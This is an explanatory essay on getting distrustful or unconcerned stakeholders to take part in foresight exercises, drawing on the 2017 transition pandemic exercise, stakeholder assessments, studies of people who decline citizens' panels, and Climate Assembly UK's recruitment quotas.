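# Engaging reluctant participants in foresight exercises: people who distrust one another and people who do not see the issue as urgent

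## What these exercises are and why some people stay away

A participatory foresight exercise is an organised session in which stakeholders (people and organisations that can affect an issue or be affected by it) work through possible futures together, rather than leaving this to analysts. Governments use these exercises to rehearse emergencies, regions use them to plan for a changing climate, and opponents in political conflicts have used them to explore where the conflict could lead. A convenor, which can be a person or an organisation, invites the participants and is responsible for the event, while a facilitator runs the session. The format assumes that the people whose decisions matter will attend and take part in earnest.

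An exercise in Washington on 13 January 2017 shows how that assumption can fail. A week before Donald Trump took office, outgoing Obama officials spent about three hours with at least 30 members of the incoming team, many of them future Cabinet members. Politico's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020) reconstructed the session from documents and interviews with more than a dozen attendees. In one scenario, a new influenza strain overwhelmed health systems in Asia and then appeared in California and Texas, and the newcomers were told they could run short of ventilators and antiviral drugs. The law required the exercise, so most of the right people attended. But some Obama officials thought many of their guests had come only to meet the requirement, and one recalled people calling the session stupid and asking why they had to be there. A former senior Trump official said that his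 colleagues rejected anything associated with Obama, and that the president-elect took little interest in "things that might happen".

Those named dispute this account. A spokesperson for Betsy DeVos, the incoming education secretary, called it a "hit piece", and the Commerce Department denied that its incoming secretary, Wilbur Ross, had dozed off. The harshest recollections came from Obama officials in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were assigning blame. None of Politico's sources argued that one meeting could have dramatically altered events, and roughly two-thirds of the Trump representatives had left the administration by then, so it would have retained little of the lesson even if everyone had paid attention. Still, if the accounts are even half right, a convenor with legal backing and a well-chosen subject failed to win over many of the participants.

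### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, offered only as a possibility. Scenarios normally come in sets. According to *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024), a synthesis of four systematic reviews, a set of climate scenarios should be plausible, meaning consistent with the system's known physical processes, and divergent, meaning it covers a broad range of plausible conditions.

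Scenario exercises are easy for sceptics to join, because nobody has to believe that a scenario is likely in order to work with it. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes the Danish version of the method, in which participants criticise all the scenarios and take what they can use, without picking a favourite or judging which is most probable. The drawback is that people can dismiss a scenario as merely possible, whereas a forecast gives a number that somebody has to rebut.

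### Three formats

In a scenario workshop, participants build or discuss a set of scenarios. The Danish Board of Technology, which the government founded in 1986, writes the scenarios beforehand and brings together citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts for about two days. Participants first discuss the scenarios' strengths and weaknesses, drawing on their own experience. They then develop their own visions, borrowing whatever elements they like. Finally, they split into theme groups to draft proposals and list the financial, organisational, political and technical obstacles. In a plenary session, they rank the proposals and turn the best into an action plan that assigns responsibility for each step.

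Andersen and Jæger give the example of a 1992 project on ecological housing in four Danish communities. Each scenario described a day in a family's life in 2010. In one, a Mr Hansen phones his kitchen while driving home so that the freezer will move a ready-made meal to the microwave. Each participant attended two workshops of 20 to 25 people, the first with their counterparts from the other communities and the second with people from their own community. The project produced a national plan for urban ecology, which the Danish environment ministry partly carried out.

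In other exercises, participants write the scenarios themselves. *Participatory scenario planning*, by Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, describes a common technique. The group chooses two highly uncertain drivers of change, such as the strength of the economy and the strength of government, and combines the extremes of each to get four outlines, each of which becomes a story. The group then works back from these futures to the present and asks what would have to happen, and who would have to do it. Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues (2015), in *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research*, compared 23 such projects and found a median of three workshops, typically a day each, within a process that lasted a median of 12 months.

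In a role-play simulation, each participant plays a character. Typically everyone reads the same background sheet, and each player also receives private instructions on what their character wants and cannot concede. The players then try to negotiate a decision within a time limit. Afterwards they drop their roles and discuss what happened, often comparing notes with other groups that played the same game and reached a different outcome. The agreement has no force outside the exercise, which is useful for the discussion and the experience of arguing someone else's case.

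A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or game in which participants respond to a scenario as it unfolds, usually in turns. The facilitator describes an event, the participants explain what their organisations would do, and a new development then complicates the situation. Most exercises end with a review of the gaps the discussion exposed. The 2017 session was rather passive. The participants sat around a rectangle of tables with binders and went through a pandemic, a cyber incident, a terrorist attack and a case study of Hurricane Sandy, and the incoming team mostly listened. Emergency planners also run far larger exercises of a similar kind. In July 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days on an imaginary storm whose surge topped the levees around New Orleans, according to *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a release from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency.

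### Three purposes

Organisers choose among these formats for different reasons, and the reason determines who has to be there.

Some exercises are meant to show what could happen and whether people are ready for it. They need people who know how the system works and people who can act on the findings. Without the second group, a workshop risks becoming "collective dreaming", as Thomson and Nikulina (2024) put it in describing a scenario method for a regional authority. These exercises succeed if plans improve. By that measure, the New Orleans exercise did some good but fell short for reasons unrelated to reluctance. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports Senator Susan Collins's complaint that funding cuts had shrunk the exercise and that a follow-up session slipped to July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina. State and local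 officials replied that they had used ideas from the exercise and that these had limited the harm.

Other organisers want to change how the participants deal with one another. They need people from the different sides, including the difficult ones, and even very good scenarios will not help much if the sides never speak again. Hamann and colleagues say that the scenarios are usually not the most important outcome and that the collaboration more often is. These organisers succeed if the participants form new working relationships, which an organiser can only observe some time after the event.

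The remaining purpose is to raise concern about an issue. Success depends on whether people who do not yet care about the issue care more after the exercise, and for how long. Making already worried experts more worried achieves very little. Few projects set out to raise concern. Of the 23 that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared, only three aimed to raise awareness of future changes and confront scepticism, for instance about climate change. Of the others, nine aimed mainly to support local decisions, six to help groups learn from one another, and five to bring local views into research.

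Sponsors often want several of these things at once. *Participatory Methods Toolkit* (Slocum, 2003), a manual for practitioners, advises them to rank their objectives and separates exercises meant to reach a consensus from those meant to map the range of views. Sponsors who don't rank their objectives may well choose participants for their ability to analyse the problem, even though they also hope to change sceptics' minds.

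### Distrust and low concern

A reluctant participant is anyone on the invitation list who holds back, whether by declining, by sending a deputy or by sitting through the day with their arms folded. From the outside these people look much alike, but their reasons differ. Distrustful participants doubt the good faith of the convenor or of the others in the room. Unconcerned participants think the issue unreal, remote or less pressing than other matters. A person can be either, both or neither. Imagine a coastal town whose council invites residents to plan for flooding:

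| | Thinks flooding is pressing | Thinks flooding is unreal, remote or minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the council and the other guests** | A harbour engineer who has asked for a flood plan for years | A shopkeeper who likes the council but has this season's trade to worry about |
| **Distrusts them** | A farmer whose fields already flood, and who suspects that the council has decided to give them up | A developer who thinks the council exaggerated the flood maps to stop him building |

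The engineer only needs to know when and where to come. The farmer needs evidence that the decision is still open. More data on rising water wouldn't help, because he has already seen the water himself. The shopkeeper needs a reason to give up a working day. The developer is the hardest case because his distrust and his lack of urgency reinforce each other. He doubts the maps because of who drew them. If the accounts of the 2017 session are fair, some of the incoming officials had roughly the same objections.

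Steps that help distrustful people take part can put off those who don't see the issue as urgent, and vice versa. Suppose the council promises that nobody will quote or name the participants. The farmer can now explore a compromise without his neighbours hearing of it. But the shopkeeper has no dangerous opinion to protect, so she gains nothing and loses any benefit from being seen there or from a public result. If the council instead opens with a frightening film of the town under water, that might convince the shopkeeper that the issue is urgent, but the developer will take it as proof that the council is pushing an agenda. A long series of meetings gives trust time to grow, but it also takes a lot of time from people who care little about the issue.

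Letting participants set the agenda has a similar drawback. It reassures people who suspect the exercise is rigged, but *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* includes evidence that local participants tend to favour current needs over long-term change and to set aside distant causes as abstract. The discussion can therefore move away from the issue the convenor wanted to discuss.

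Compulsion can at least get people to attend. Before Trump's second inauguration, the White House (2025) again held the exercise that the law requires, this time with two hours on threats such as terrorism and avian flu, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that most of his designated Cabinet nominees attended. It is unclear from these reports whether anyone was persuaded, and most convenors cannot compel people to attend.

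Some reluctance fits neither column of the table. The 2024 synthesis describes participants in one African project who did not want to write unpleasant scenarios after a long, unstable transition following a revolution, and some Indigenous people in the Arctic who have reservations about discussing possible future events at all. A convenor who treated either case as suspicion or indifference would probably choose the wrong remedy.

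### How the practice spread and what reviews report

Scenario work began in organisations that could order their staff to attend. It grew out of military planning during and after the Second World War, and in the following decades Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, became known for thinking through how a nuclear war might go. In the 1970s Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where planners wrote scenarios for the company's managers. Public and multi-party uses followed. In the early 1990s the Mont Fleur exercise brought together South Africans from opposing camps to consider the country's future, and Denmark ran workshops on housing, a format that then spread through European Commission projects. Environmental researchers took up scenario planning over the same period, and more recently organisers have run tabletop exercises on artificial general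 intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks).

As these exercises moved beyond the military and business, organisers had less authority over participants. The methods have not fully adapted to this, especially for participants who do not see the issue as urgent. Andersen and Jæger advise choosing a topic on which people already agree that local action is necessary, and the Danish project picked communities that already had some good experience of urban ecology. Slocum warns that it is hard to build enthusiasm for a topic that interests nobody. This is sensible advice for running a good workshop, but it also steers organisers towards people who need little persuading.

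The 2024 synthesis gives the broadest picture of current practice, drawing on four reviews that cover 112 case studies in total, some of which may overlap. All four found that participants commonly learn from one another and come to understand their shared situation better. It is unclear whether the exercises have lasting effects, largely because so few projects check. Of the 23 projects compared by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues, 11 monitored their effects, only three kept monitoring after the project ended, and two showed strong evidence of long-term impact. The researchers who ran these projects also supplied the data, which probably makes the results look better than they were. The 2024 synthesis covered only peer-reviewed journals, so it missed much of what governments, firms and consultants do.

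The evidence on absence is thinner but fairly consistent. In eight of the 23 projects, powerful stakeholders such as industry, large landowners or decision-makers were missing or poorly represented, and the researchers thought this had undermined the credibility of the process. A review of 42 projects in mountain regions noted that international institutions were absent, with possible consequences for budgets and cross-border cooperation. These findings do not distinguish stakeholders who refused an invitation from those who never received one, and a convenor would have to handle the two cases quite differently.

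## Finding out why people hold back before inviting them

A convenor who only sends out invitations will learn who declined but seldom why. People give polite excuses, and many don't reply. By then it is also awkward to change the date, the title or the host, any of which may have put them off. Mediators in public disputes avoid this by doing a stakeholder assessment before any exercise. They interview people confidentially about who has a stake, what they want and on what terms they would attend. Murphy and Page explain in *A Framework for Conducting Situation Assessments* (2019), a guide for university outreach staff, that the idea comes from two-party mediation, in which the mediator meets each side alone before bringing them together.

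### The steps of an assessment

Murphy and Page draw heavily on Lawrence Susskind, an MIT planning professor and a leading figure in consensus building, in which a group negotiates until everyone, or nearly everyone, can live with the result. MIT's *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* describes his version of the assessment.

The convenor chooses a neutral assessor, checks informally that the choice suits the other main parties, and then hires the assessor to do the interviews. Convenors can do the interviews themselves, but they rarely get frank answers. DataHaven's *Overview of Multi-Stakeholder Consensus Building* gives two reasons: convenors usually have a position on the issue, and they often control money or decisions that the interviewee wants. For example, a charity hoping for a grant from a foundation is unlikely to tell the foundation that its workshop sounds pointless.

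The convenor and the assessor then list the obvious groups and people who can speak for them. Murphy and Page want at least one interviewee from every identifiable viewpoint, and they leave the final choice to the assessor. That seems wise, because a sponsor will tend to favour people who are already willing to talk to it.

The assessor normally meets these people one at a time and promises not to attribute anything they say to them or their organisation, in speech or in writing. An interview commits nobody to anything further (PlannersWeb, 2002), so people who would refuse a workshop may still agree to talk.

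Each interviewee also suggests others to interview, so that the convenor can find stakeholders whom nobody had thought to invite. The MIT guide recommends asking for people who could help or block the process. In the next round, the convenor interviews those whose names came up several times, especially from people who otherwise disagree.

Next, the assessor drafts a report with the groups and their concerns, a possible agenda, timetable and budget, and a recommendation on whether to go ahead. Everyone interviewed receives the draft and can correct it. In Susskind's version, the final report names every interviewee in an appendix. The promise of confidentiality covers only what people said, so their employers can still find out that they spoke, which matters a great deal to people who are frightened. An assessor who expects this to be a problem should leave out the appendix, or at least warn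 people before interviewing them.

The stakeholders then hold an organisational meeting and decide for themselves whether to proceed.

These assessments can be expensive. The Consensus Building Institute (2008), a non-profit mediation organisation, reviewed more than 40 and found that they involved 10 to 198 interviews and cost $2,000 to $150,000. A one-day workshop hardly justifies the upper end of that range. DataHaven also describes a short form, in which the assessor has a few off-the-record conversations and reports back orally. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2015), recommends a more thorough assessment when the parties hope to reach an agreement than when they will only give advice.

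Even a short assessment changes the situation it examines. Catherine Barnes, who has long experience of running dialogues in divided societies, calls consultation an intervention. Barnes (2026) points out in *Process Design* that the choice of interviewees and questions already shapes the process, and that good questions can get people thinking about other points of view before they meet. A clumsy choice can presumably also do harm, for example if the farmers hear that the assessor saw the council's friends first.

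### Questions that do not presuppose concern

"How worried are you about flooding?" is a poor opening question. Someone who isn't worried will either say so and stop or invent a worry to be polite. Murphy and Page begin more neutrally, by asking people to describe current circumstances. But their next question asks the interviewee to imagine that efforts to address the issue have succeeded, which assumes there is an issue to address.

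Planners at Shell reportedly used more open-ended questions. The Good Men Project reproduces a version from Gill Ringland's book *Scenarios*, with a warning that such copies may not be reliable. The interviewer asked what the critical issues for the future were and, when the conversation slowed, what the person would want to know from a genuine clairvoyant. A shopkeeper might ask about rents. The assessor then knows that she cares about rents and can find out whether flooding affects them.

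For the coastal town, an assessor could ask:

- What will take up most of your time and money over the next few years?
- If a clairvoyant could answer one question about this town in 2040, what would you ask?
- Where does flooding come among the things you deal with, if it comes anywhere?
- What do you expect to happen if everyone carries on as now?
- Have you taken part in anything like this before, and what came of it?
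- What could go wrong for you if you came?
- Whose name on the invitation would put you off?
- Whose absence would make the day a waste of time?

Some people find questions like the second one baffling. *7 questions futures technique* (2018), a post by a British government team on the Foresight Projects blog, suggests preparing closed questions as prompts. The team also found that academics were happy to talk while chief executives had less time, so it recommends sending invitations in batches to keep the views balanced. The assessor should also write down people's own words. Stein's *Case Study* (2014) reports that interviewees in Dover, New Hampshire, one of the towns in the New England Climate Adaptation Project, worried about fiercer storms but typically did not call this climate change.

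### Dialogue interviews

Adam Kahane developed transformative scenario planning, a five-step method in which people from all sides of a stuck situation build scenarios together to change it. According to O'Reilly's *Resources*, an extract from his book, organisers hold what he calls dialogue interviews during the first step, convening, when they look for allies and recruit the team that will write the scenarios.

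These interviews are looser than Susskind's. u-school's *Dialogue Interview*, a guide from a related tradition, tells interviewers to suspend judgement, see the situation from the other person's point of view and ask the questions that occur to them as they listen. Interviewers may also find a partner for a future project. Murphy and Page instead want the assessor to ask everyone the same core questions in the same order, which makes the answers easier to compare.

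The aims also differ. Susskind's assessor wants to know whether the parties could reach an agreement, and writes a report that they can check. Kahane's interviewer wants to find people who would work together on an account of their situation, and starts building the relationship during the interview. In Mexico, Kahane was invited in by a small group of business people, intellectuals and activists who disagreed about a good deal but all thought the country's situation problematic. He and his colleagues talked to 160 people in a few days, which he called "a bit ridiculous" in Wild Culture's *Adam Kahane on Collaborating with the Enemy*, and summed up their concerns as insecurity, illegality and inequity. That summary is a useful start for an agenda, but it doesn't show whose concerns were left out or what would have kept any of the 160 from taking part. An organiser who wants to know why people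 hold back probably needs to ask a few fixed questions about this, and can leave the rest of the conversation open.

Neither approach suits unconcerned people very well. Murphy and Page list low concern as a reason to consider something other than an assessment. In the Spanish edition of his book, CNDH's *La planificación transformadora por escenarios* (2019), Kahane recommends his method to people who find their situation unacceptable, unstable or unsustainable. This advice is reasonable for settling a dispute but bad for an organiser who hopes to raise concern, because that organiser needs the interviews to find out why concern is low.

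### What people said after declining

For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, the political scientist Vincent Jacquet (2017) interviewed 34 people who had turned down places on three Belgian citizens' panels with members chosen by lot: the G1000, a one-day national event; the G100, a weekend in one municipality; and the Climate Citizens Parliament, which a province ran over three weekends. The organisers covered travel, food and childcare but paid no fee. About 3% of those approached for each panel accepted. For the G100, volunteers rang 115 randomly chosen numbers and three people came. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, a later study, reports that initial response rates to such invitations are usually low too, at well below 10%.

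Jacquet found six reasons for declining, and many people had more than one. Three came up often: people preferred to spend their free time on family or work, could not make the dates, or believed the panel would have no effect. Fewer people felt unqualified, disliked speaking in groups, or rejected politics altogether. Doubt about climate change was not among the reasons, although 14 of the interviewees had turned down the climate panel.

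Some people with a clash of dates were sorry to miss the panel, while others admitted that they were glad of the excuse. Those who expected it to have no effect wanted some sign that its message would reach people outside the room, though they did not demand binding decisions. One businessman had searched the internet for the G1000's "potential levers" before deciding that it had none. A construction worker would have given his opinion on a new roundabout but not on the social security system.

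A neutral convenor may not win over people who reject politics. The G1000 and the G100 had no connection with the authorities, and their organisers stressed this, but the interviewees who rejected politics still assumed that "the political system" was behind all three panels.

Jacquet looked for a range of views in his 34 interviews, so his counts do not measure how common each reason is in the population. The interviews also leave out anyone who refused both the panel and the researcher. The G1000 interviewees were recalling a decision from about three years earlier or more. All 34 people would have spoken only for themselves, whereas officials, companies and campaign groups have members, employers and opponents to think about. I expect them to worry more about reprisals and about what their presence seems to endorse.

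### Reasons and responses

Jacquet's reasons overlap with the ones that practitioners plan for, and together they give an assessor a list to listen for.

| Reason | How it shows in an interview | Response | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Disputes the figures, or says it has always flooded here | Include a scenario in which the threat stays mild, and ask nobody to accept any scenario as a forecast | Design |
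| Remoteness in time | Talks in detail about next year and vaguely about anything later | Start from decisions due now that will last for decades | Framing |
| Rival priorities | Keeps returning to staff, rents or children | Connect the issue to those subjects; shorten the session and pay for time | Framing, terms |
| Lack of influence | Asks who will read the results | Get a named decision-maker to promise a written reply | Terms |
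| Fear of lending legitimacy | Asks who else is coming and who will see the list | State that attendance is not endorsement, and allow public dissent | Terms |
| Fear of reprisal | Speaks freely only when the note-taking stops | Promise anonymity if the convenor can keep the promise; otherwise find the information elsewhere | Terms, selection |
| Suspicion of the convenor or funders | Asks who is paying and who wrote the scenarios | Disclose the funding and share control with co-convenors from other sides | Terms |
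| Earlier consultations that changed nothing | Describes the last one, with dates | Explain what happened to the earlier proposals before asking for more | Terms |
| Feeling unqualified, or dislike of groups | Suggests inviting an expert instead | Ask for specific local knowledge, and use small groups | Selection, design |

The first reason people give may not be the real one, as Jacquet's clashing dates show. A simple check is to ask, "If we fixed that, would you come?" Someone who then raises a new objection probably has another reason they haven't mentioned.

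Suspicion of the organizers and disappointment with earlier consultations can sound alike, but they need different remedies. Barnes recommends co-convenors to protect against perceptions of bias or hidden agendas. Co-convenors will not do much for someone who complains that nobody acted on the last report, because a better-run meeting could still lead to the same result.

### Ten interviews about a flood plan

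Suppose the council of the coastal town plans a workshop called "Our Town in 2070" on a Saturday in August at the town hall. Before sending invitations, it hires an assessor from outside the area, who interviews ten people.

| Interviewee | What they said | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour engineer | Will come on any day, and suggests talking to a pump technician | None |
| Shopkeeper | August pays for her winter | Rival priorities |
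| Care-home manager | Cannot leave a shift uncovered | Rival priorities |
| Hotel owner | Far too busy in August | Rival priorities |
| Caravan-park owner | Plans to sell up within five years | Remoteness in time |
| Farmer | Has found a surveyor's stakes across his field | Suspicion of the convenor |
| Residents' association chair | Sent in 30 pages last time and heard nothing | Earlier consultation |
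| Campaigner against a sea wall | Expects the council to claim her group's support | Fear of lending legitimacy |
| Pump technician | Knows which pumps fail, and that his employer wants this kept quiet | Fear of reprisal |
| Developer | Calls the flood maps guesswork, and has an appeal against them in March | Disbelief |

The date is the easiest thing to fix. The council moves the workshop to a Tuesday in November, cuts it to half a day and pays for cover at the care home. This satisfies the shopkeeper and the care-home manager. When the assessor offers the hotel owner the new date, she says she redecorates in November. August was evidently not the real obstacle, and further questions show that she, like the caravan-park owner, thinks of flooding as a problem for whoever comes next. The council therefore drops 2070 from the workshop's title and spends part of the session on insurance and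 resale values over the next ten years.

The assessor asks the council about the farmer's stakes and learns that a consultant has marked out a line of flood defences that would leave the farmer's fields unprotected, though the councillors have not yet voted. The council agrees to explain this in the invitation and to include scenarios with the line in different places. It also sends the residents' chair an account of what it did with the earlier proposals, including the ones it rejected. The campaigner gets a written statement that attending implies no support for the plan.

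The technician should stay away, because even an unattributed remark about a particular pump could identify him to his employer. The assessor leaves his account out of the report, and the council asks the company for its maintenance records, which it could have done without his account.

The developer is better off staying away until March, because anything he concedes about the maps before then could weaken his appeal. The council takes his site off the agenda, so it can plan for the rest of the town without him, and offers him a place at a later session.

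Ten interviews reveal reasons but say little about numbers. Two complaints about August do not prove that the town would turn out in November.

### When to hold no exercise

Sometimes the assessor should advise the convenor to drop the idea. Murphy and Page list conditions that make collaboration less promising, including a key party that refuses to take part, participants who expect to do better in court, and a sponsor who cannot give the facilitator enough independence. They were writing about negotiated agreements, and a foresight exercise can work under some conditions that would make a negotiation fail. For example, they consider it a bad sign if the parties agree on little, but Kahane intends his method for people who cannot even agree on what the problem is.

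For a foresight exercise, any one of these findings should normally be enough to stop:

- The convenor has already taken the decision that participants think they can influence, and will not reopen it.
- A party whose presence is essential to the purpose gains more by staying away, and no reasonable change of terms would alter that.
- Taking part would expose people to retaliation, and the convenor cannot protect them.
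- The sponsor insists on controlling what the participants conclude.

If the decision is final, an exercise about whether to take it is a sham, and people will remember that when they are next invited. The council could still hold an honest exercise on how to carry out the decision, if it states that purpose in the invitation.

Whether a party gains by staying away depends on its alternatives. Negotiators call the best of these its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The assessor can ask what would happen to the party if the exercise went ahead without it, and what would happen if nothing changed. For example, a company that profits from delay has little reason to help anyone plan.

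Under Susskind's rule, the process cannot go forward if key groups refuse to attend even one organisational meeting. This makes sense for an agreement that an absent party could wreck, but it also lets a key group that likes things as they are block the process by staying away. Since a foresight exercise binds nobody, a convenor who mainly wants to prepare the other participants can reasonably proceed and say openly who is missing. If the aim is to improve relations between two sides, there is no point in holding the exercise with only one of them.

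Most of the assessment reports in the Consensus Building Institute's review recommended some form of mediation, but many did not, including one on oil and gas development at Otero Mesa in New Mexico. Sponsors typically contracted for the assessment separately from any mediation. This probably makes it easier for assessors to advise against mediation, since an assessor who expects to run it has a financial reason to recommend it. The University of Utah's *What is this situation ready for?* warns that overusing collaboration can lower trust in government, but also that wrongly judging a situation unready leaves problems unaddressed and people feeling ignored.

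If the assessment finds that the exercise should not go ahead as planned, Murphy and Page advise the assessor to explain why in the report, without identifying anyone, and to suggest an alternative. The parties might jointly commission research on a fact they dispute, or go to court. If people object only to the convenor, the assessor should already have the names of hosts they would accept from the interviews.

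## Choosing and recruiting participants

The coastal town's council can learn from ten interviews why people hold back, but it still has to decide who gets the remaining workshop places. Several common ways of drawing up the invitation list leave out most reluctant people.

### Whom scenario projects invite

In *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021) reviewed 30 European projects, many on land use, water or energy. They started from 198 journal articles published between 2003 and 2016 and kept those that described the participants and methods in enough detail, so the sample probably makes the field look better than it is.

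The usual argument for including stakeholders is that people who help make scenarios are more likely to use them. Organisers also wanted local knowledge, and many hoped that participants would learn something. They mostly brought stakeholders in early, to describe the present situation and to list and rank the forces that could change it. In some projects stakeholders also wrote the scenarios or commented on drafts. Fewer organisers kept them involved in the last stage, turning the scenarios into policy.

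Distrustful people are poorly served by an exercise in which they hand over what they know and somebody else decides what follows from it. Andersen and colleagues use the term "strawman participation" for exercises in which people attend but cannot shape the result. They also describe an exception, a land-use project called PRELUDE, in which the European Environment Agency put a group of stakeholders in charge of the scenarios and limited itself and the experts to a supporting role. The organisers reported a strong feeling of ownership among participants. They thought the responsibility had led participants to look for a common solution instead of repeating fixed positions.

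The most common participants across the 30 projects were professionals who represented an organisation. Only five projects reported including citizens, and in some of those the people described as citizens were teachers, pastors or heads of local associations. The researchers were often vague about how they had chosen participants. Many also had trouble recruiting enough people. For example, a forestry project in northern Sweden invited 70 people and recruited 14.

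In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright argue that people affected by an issue often have no part in decisions about it. Some scenario methods, including one of their own, study these people without requiring them to be present. Inviting them solves only part of the problem, because powerful people who stand to lose may praise a local proposal in public and work against it in private. An organiser who accepts this needs to list both the people who will live with the outcome and those who could block it. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on philosophy and a long study of Danish town planning than on trials of scenario workshops.

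*Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning* (2023) examines who took part in 15 planning processes, with 27 workshops in total, in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Women made up at least half of the participants in only two processes, and between 10% and 40% in ten. These figures are approximate because the researchers used software to infer gender from names where participant lists did not record it. Many of the processes included hardly anyone from outside government, and few involved marginalised groups.

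Most of this looks like neglect. The organisers had little time or money, recruited through their own or the government's existing contacts, and tended to think of diversity as having every department represented. When they asked for senior officials, they often got older men. Government partners also influenced who was invited. Those in Honduras asked for farmers' representatives, while some elsewhere preferred a more exclusive workshop.

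Most of the missing people had apparently never been invited, so they had not refused to take part. Offering reassurance or payment makes no difference to people who are not invited.

### Grids, referrals, hand-picking and open invitations

Many organisers start by listing everyone with a possible stake, scoring each for influence over the issue and interest in it, and plotting the scores on a grid. They invite the people who score high on both. The usual advice for those with influence but little interest is to keep them satisfied, which in practice often means an occasional briefing.

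Scoring people on interest works reasonably well for distrustful people, since opponents of a flood plan are interested in it, but it excludes unconcerned people. The caravan-park owner in the coastal town, who plans to sell up within five years, would score close to zero and only be sent a newsletter. The council can fix this by also scoring exposure, meaning how much flooding could affect someone whether or not they think about it. People with high exposure and low interest are the ones to invite if the purpose is to raise concern.

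Another method is referral, or snowballing, in which participants suggest further participants, as interviewees do in a stakeholder assessment. This makes distrustful people easier to reach, because the suggestion comes from someone they know. But the organiser has to start separately in each camp, or the referrals will stay within one group. Referral is much worse at finding unconcerned people. When asked who should come to a workshop on flooding, most people name someone who talks about flooding. It is better to ask who would lose money in a flood but never comes to meetings like this.

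Organisers can also hand-pick people from every side, as they did with the 22 participants of Mont Fleur. Distrustful people can then see someone they respect on the list, which probably helps more than any promise of neutrality. The danger is that organisers choose the opponents they find agreeable. To guard against this, the researchers on CLIMSAVE, a European project on climate adaptation, first set criteria for the groups they needed, then set a minimum quota for each group, and only then looked for individuals.

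Unconcerned people are also easy to miss because they seldom organize. Farmers have a union and the campaigners have a chairperson, but nobody speaks for residents who have never thought about the sea wall. The council would have to include "low concern" in its selection criteria and seek these residents out.

Selecting for personal qualities can also distort the choice of participants. The PRELUDE organisers held that participants should be able to step back from their institution's position and commit to an open-ended creative process. Such people make a workshop go better, but they are less likely to be the ones whose reluctance was a problem.

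An open invitation is the cheapest method, and nobody can complain of having been excluded. But it produces self-selection bias, because people who choose to attend differ from those who decline. A public meeting on flood defences will attract farmers, campaigners and perhaps a coachload of their supporters, but not shopkeepers who don't see flooding as urgent. Open meetings therefore suit an organiser who wants to hear from angry people and can manage an unbalanced group, but they are close to useless for reaching people who are indifferent.

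### Climate Assembly UK

Sortition is selection by lottery, usually balanced so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. An organiser can add an attitude quota, which reserves places for people who hold a given view of the issue.

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019 to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament wrote to randomly chosen addresses, about 30,000 judging by the published response rate. It drew 80% of them from the whole country and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. 1,748 people replied that they were interested and free on the dates, a response rate of 5.8%. The organisers describe 3–7% as typical for British assemblies.

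Everyone who replied also answered a few questions about themselves, including how concerned they were about climate change. The Sortition Foundation, which ran the lottery, then used a computer to draw 110 people who matched the population on concern as well as on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and urban or rural home. The population figures for concern came from a July 2019 Ipsos MORI poll. Of the 110 people selected, 108 came to the first weekend.

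| Concern about climate change | UK population | Assembly members | Share of assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 52% | 53 | 49.1% |
| Fairly concerned | 33% | 35 | 32.4% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 16 | 14.8% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 3 | 2.8% |
| Other | 1% | 1 | 0.9% |

The organisers deliberately recruited slightly more people from the two low-concern groups than their 14% share of the population required, giving them 19 places (17.6%). The extra places all went to people who were "not very concerned". People who were "not at all concerned" got three places, although their share of the population called for five. A convenor who wants firm sceptics to take part should set a separate quota for them, because a combined quota will probably fill up with people who are only mildly indifferent.

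The quota improved the mix. One member said he had feared an influx of passionate people, and was surprised to meet everyone from those who saw a crisis to those in "complete denial". But a quota cannot remove self-selection within each group. Someone who is not at all concerned about climate change but offers to spend the originally planned four weekends on it is unusual, perhaps more curious or more argumentative than others who share that view. The assembly also had no quota for distrust. A convenor who worries about distrust could ask on the reply form how much people trust the host, and balance on that too. It's best not to announce either quota beforehand, since keen applicants could pretend to be indifferent to improve their chances.

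### Who is willing to take part

Many organisers assume that people who are fed up with politics will not want to spend a day discussing policy. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse supported this view in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), arguing that most Americans dislike political involvement, put up with it only to keep corrupt politicians in check, and would gladly leave politics alone if it were cleaner.

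Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account predicts that people will withdraw from politics as it gets cleaner. In one of several tests of this account, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if those groups had more. Only 8% answered as the account predicts. Another 62% showed the opposite pattern, wanting more involvement in cleaner politics, and the remaining 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

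In a larger survey, 83% of respondents said they were at least somewhat interested in attending a session where citizens would discuss policy. Younger people, people on lower incomes and members of racial minorities were more interested than others, which reverses the usual pattern for voting and party politics.

Answering a survey requires no commitment, so Neblo and colleagues also invited people in 13 congressional districts to a real online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress. Taking part meant an hour at a fixed time, some reading and four surveys. Of those invited, 65% agreed. The researchers gave places to a random part of this group, and 34% of those given places turned up. If everyone who agreed had received a place, about 22% of those invited would presumably have come. This is far below 83% but still high for a request from a stranger.

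It is also far above the roughly 3% who accepted places on the Belgian panels that Jacquet studied. Differences in recruitment and in the time required help explain the gap. The Americans already answered surveys for a research company and could take part from home in an hour, whereas the Belgians were unexpectedly invited to spend a whole day or weekend away from home. The Belgian figure is the safer guide for a convenor writing to strangers.

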